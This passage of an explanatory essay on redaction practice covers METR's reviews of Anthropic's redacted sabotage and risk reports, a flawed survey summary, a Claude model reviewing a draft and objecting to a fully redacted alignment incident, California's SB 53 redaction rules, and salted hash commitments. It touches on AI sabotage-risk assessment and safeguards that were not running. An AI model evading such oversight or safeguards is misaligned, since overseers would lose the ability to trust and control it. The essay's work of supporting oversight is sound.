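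A reader of the public version still has to trust that it has no unmarked cuts, because he can't check. METR had both versions and confirmed that the public report indicated the redactions accurately. It considered this valuable because it gave the public some assurance that the rest of the text was unaffected.

For a survey of 1,000 attack methods, a general notice that material had been removed was better than marking each redaction, because the marks would have shown an attacker where to look. A rival learns much less from a mark over a company's training details, since every rival already knows that the company has a training method. Readers of a safety report also need to follow its argument step by step, so they lose more if they can't locate the gaps.

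### A summary in place of the evidence

METR asked for one change to the redactions. Anthropic had removed its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. METR recommended summarising this evidence because it seemed especially important in supporting the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks and that the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1.

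The final version therefore stated that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in *effective compute* used to train Opus 4, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The public learned what kind of evidence existed and who had seen it, but not the estimate itself.

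A researcher can do the same for the controller report by replacing the six pages with a note: "This section gives a method for taking control of the device. An independent engineer tested it successfully on two units." A plant manager who reads that has a much better reason to act than one who sees a black bar. The note also confirms to attackers that the method works, so she should include it only if the rest of the report already makes that clear.

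Besides commenting on the cuts, METR requested further evidence and questioned staff. An earlier version of its review listed six significant and 17 minor problems with the report. After both sides made revisions, the published review listed three significant and nine minor ones. An outside reader with the full text can therefore improve the public version as well as vouch for it.

### Evidence withheld without a redaction

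METR carried out two more reviews of this kind in the first half of 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it thought several supporting claims were weak, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The reviewers could not answer every question from the full text, so they also relied on evidence from outside the company.

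The other review covered the section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but considered the published evidence inadequate to establish it. METR based its own view largely on its tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any major field.

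Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the "Risks from automated R&D" section of its risk report. The section relied heavily on evidence that the public couldn't see, including internal tests and a staff survey, but Anthropic had summarised this evidence instead of redacting it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that METR did not assess whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate. A company can therefore withhold important evidence without making a redaction that anyone would think to mark or review.

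Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Opus 4.6 showed why somebody should check summaries too. Anthropic asked them, among other things, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "less than 50%". Five people initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

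METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. One missing answer doesn't change the result much, but the survey was the main evidence for the company's claim. A public reader couldn't have found the mistake, because the sentence looked complete. METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

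METR's access was also limited, since it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. A reviewer should say which originals it has read and which it knows only from the company's description, as METR does fairly consistently.

METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that let Anthropic read its text before publication and remove sensitive information. METR was allowed to tell readers if anything had been removed, but Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, and METR wants future arrangements to exclude that power.

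A veto makes favourable reviews less convincing, because readers don't know how many unfavourable ones the company stopped. In this case Anthropic let METR tell the public that a review was under way. If METR had done so and then published nothing, people could have suspected that Anthropic had blocked the review. A critical review did appear, so Anthropic didn't use its veto to block all criticism. The researcher could offer the controller's manufacturer a similar arrangement without the veto. The manufacturer could ask an outside reviewer to cut the commands, but not to stay silent about the flaw.

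The February report also redacted an appendix, and its table of contents listed "Appendix redacted" instead of the appendix's title. Readers of the table of contents couldn't tell what subject they were missing or whether it mattered. The placeholder took up less than a page, which sensibly hid the appendix's length.

### The incident that Anthropic removed entirely

Anthropic published its next risk report, which disclosed Model 2, on 14 August 2026. It included a review by Mythos 5, one of the company's own models, of part of the draft. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the review took 24 minutes.

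The model found the draft candid and largely faithful, but it made three criticisms:

- One section was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the draft relied, had failed repeatedly.
- Anthropic had redacted the whole account of an incident that was among the most informative about how well its models were aligned.

On the last point, the model wrote that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". An abstracted version leaves out names, systems and technical steps but still states what kind of incident occurred, how serious it was and what the company did about it. METR had asked for a similar summary in 2025.

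Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. According to The Next Web, the criticism about the redacted incident was not one of those two. Anthropic was unusually open in publishing a complaint about its own redaction, but readers still didn't learn what had happened or why an abstracted version would have been too dangerous.

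The reviewer declared a conflict of interest at the start: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". Anthropic had trained it, and the report was partly about whether models like it were safe. Any bias would probably make the reviewer too kind, so its praise is weak evidence. Its criticisms deserve more weight, but they could still be wrong. For example, it might have misjudged how much an abstracted account would reveal, and outsiders can't check.

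The review did have one advantage over METR's, because the model could search internal records for things the draft didn't mention, whereas an outside organisation mostly reads what a company chooses to send it. The model reported, for instance, that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the company's rating of one risk. An AI reviewer of this kind can find, with little effort, questions that an independent person should then answer.

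Anthropic already has a way to bring in such a person. Since April 2026, it has authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help keep the company to its public mission, to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested one for the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that he would request one next time at the latest. He thought better of Anthropic after reading the report, provided that the company wasn't leaving out the worst without saying so. An outside reviewer with the full record could check that, starting with the redacted incident.

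According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary by a security blogger, Anthropic withheld some passages from its August report partly to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data. A holder may therefore want to keep text from future AI models as well as from people. In that case, approved readers can still have the full text, provided none of them puts it online.

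Anthropic also removed caveats from six measures in a list of ten security measures, without showing which six. This falls between a marked cut and a general notice, because readers know how many gaps there are but not where. Hiding the locations makes sense because a mark beside a measure could tell a thief which one to test, but it gives little protection when six of the ten have caveats. A thief who picks a measure at random has a 60% chance of choosing one with a caveat, while an honest reader has to doubt all ten. If only one measure had a caveat, the thief's chance would be 10%, and hiding which one would be more worthwhile.

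### California's rules for AI companies

Most of these practices are voluntary, but California has made a few compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety documents, including a report with each new model and, for the largest developers, a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

A developer may redact these documents only where necessary for one of the following purposes:

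- to protect its trade secrets
- to protect its cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
- to comply with federal or state law

The published version must describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

An unmarked edit would break the second rule, but a general description of the cuts might satisfy it, because the law doesn't require a mark at each one. The law also doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the cuts or judge whether they remove evidence for an important claim. A developer could also abuse the exception for secrecy by saying that even describing a passage would reveal too much. This makes the duty to keep the full text especially useful, because a court or regulator that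 later gains access to it can compare the description with what the company removed.

It isn't clear how far these rules cover Anthropic's risk reports. In the February report, the company wrote that the document might serve some regulatory requirements but wasn't designed to meet them all, and that it would address the rest in separate documents. So readers can't assume that SB 53 requires Anthropic to describe every redaction in these reports and keep every original.

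### Reviewing the decision later

A review date is useful only if somebody is responsible for keeping it. Otherwise the six pages will probably stay hidden long after the plants have installed the repair, because the researcher will have moved on to other work.

In February, Anthropic said that it expected to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each new report could list the redactions in the previous one and show which still apply. In August, the company used a later report to raise its February rating of one risk from very low to low, after discovering that some of its safeguards had not been running on the platforms that outside contractors used. Reviewing old redactions wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the February report had not considered those platforms, so reviewers should also ask what the company has learned since the last report.

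### Proving that the released text is the original

When a holder releases pages she had withheld, readers may wonder whether she has changed them in the meantime. She can let them check by publishing a hash, a string of characters computed from the text, when she first withholds the pages. Anthropic publishes a hash for each new entry in its list of software flaws, and Navaie includes lists of hashes among his safeguards against people who only appear to follow the rules.

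A hash of a short passage can reveal what the passage says, although a hash of a long report reveals nothing useful about its contents. Suppose the researcher cuts one command from a log line and publishes its hash. An attacker can hash all 300 commands in the device's manual in less than a second and see which one matches. The width of the gap left by the cut only narrowed the possibilities to 20.

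She can prevent this by adding a *salt*, a long random string that she keeps secret until the release. The procedure has four steps:

1. She generates a new salt *s* for the removed passage *m*.
2. She computes *c* = H(*s*, *m*), where H is a standard hash function, and publishes *c* beside the gap.
3. She stores *s* and the exact text of *m* somewhere safe.
4. When she releases the passage, she publishes *s* as well, and anyone can recompute *c*.

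An attacker testing a guess about the passage now has to guess the salt too. A salt of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Even at a billion billion guesses a second, trying them all would take around ten trillion years. Each passage needs its own salt, because she reveals the salt when she releases the passage. An attacker could then use it to test guesses about any other passage that shared it.

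If the recomputed hash matches, readers know that the passage hasn't changed since she published *c*, because nobody can practically find another text with the same hash. She can also let an outside reviewer check the hash before the release. For instance, if METR had confirmed a published hash of an unredacted risk report, the public could later have verified that the text Anthropic released was the one METR had read.

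A matching hash proves only that the text existed by the time the hash became public. To prove an early date, she should publish the hash where other people keep independent, dated copies. A match can't show that the passage is true or that cutting it was justified, and it can't show that the passage is complete, since she may have left something out before computing the hash.

She could also cheat by preparing several versions. If she isn't sure whether the flaw affects older controllers, she can write one passage saying it does and another saying it doesn't, publish a hash of each, and later release whichever turns out to be right. A public log with one numbered hash for each gap makes this much harder. If an outside reviewer has read the passage behind each hash, she can't cheat this way without his help.

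The hash is also useless if she loses the salt or changes the original file. Even an extra space produces a completely different hash. Nor does the hash guarantee that she will release the text, since she might refuse, forget or die. She could therefore give the full text and the salt to a committee member, with written instructions to publish them once the review condition has been met.
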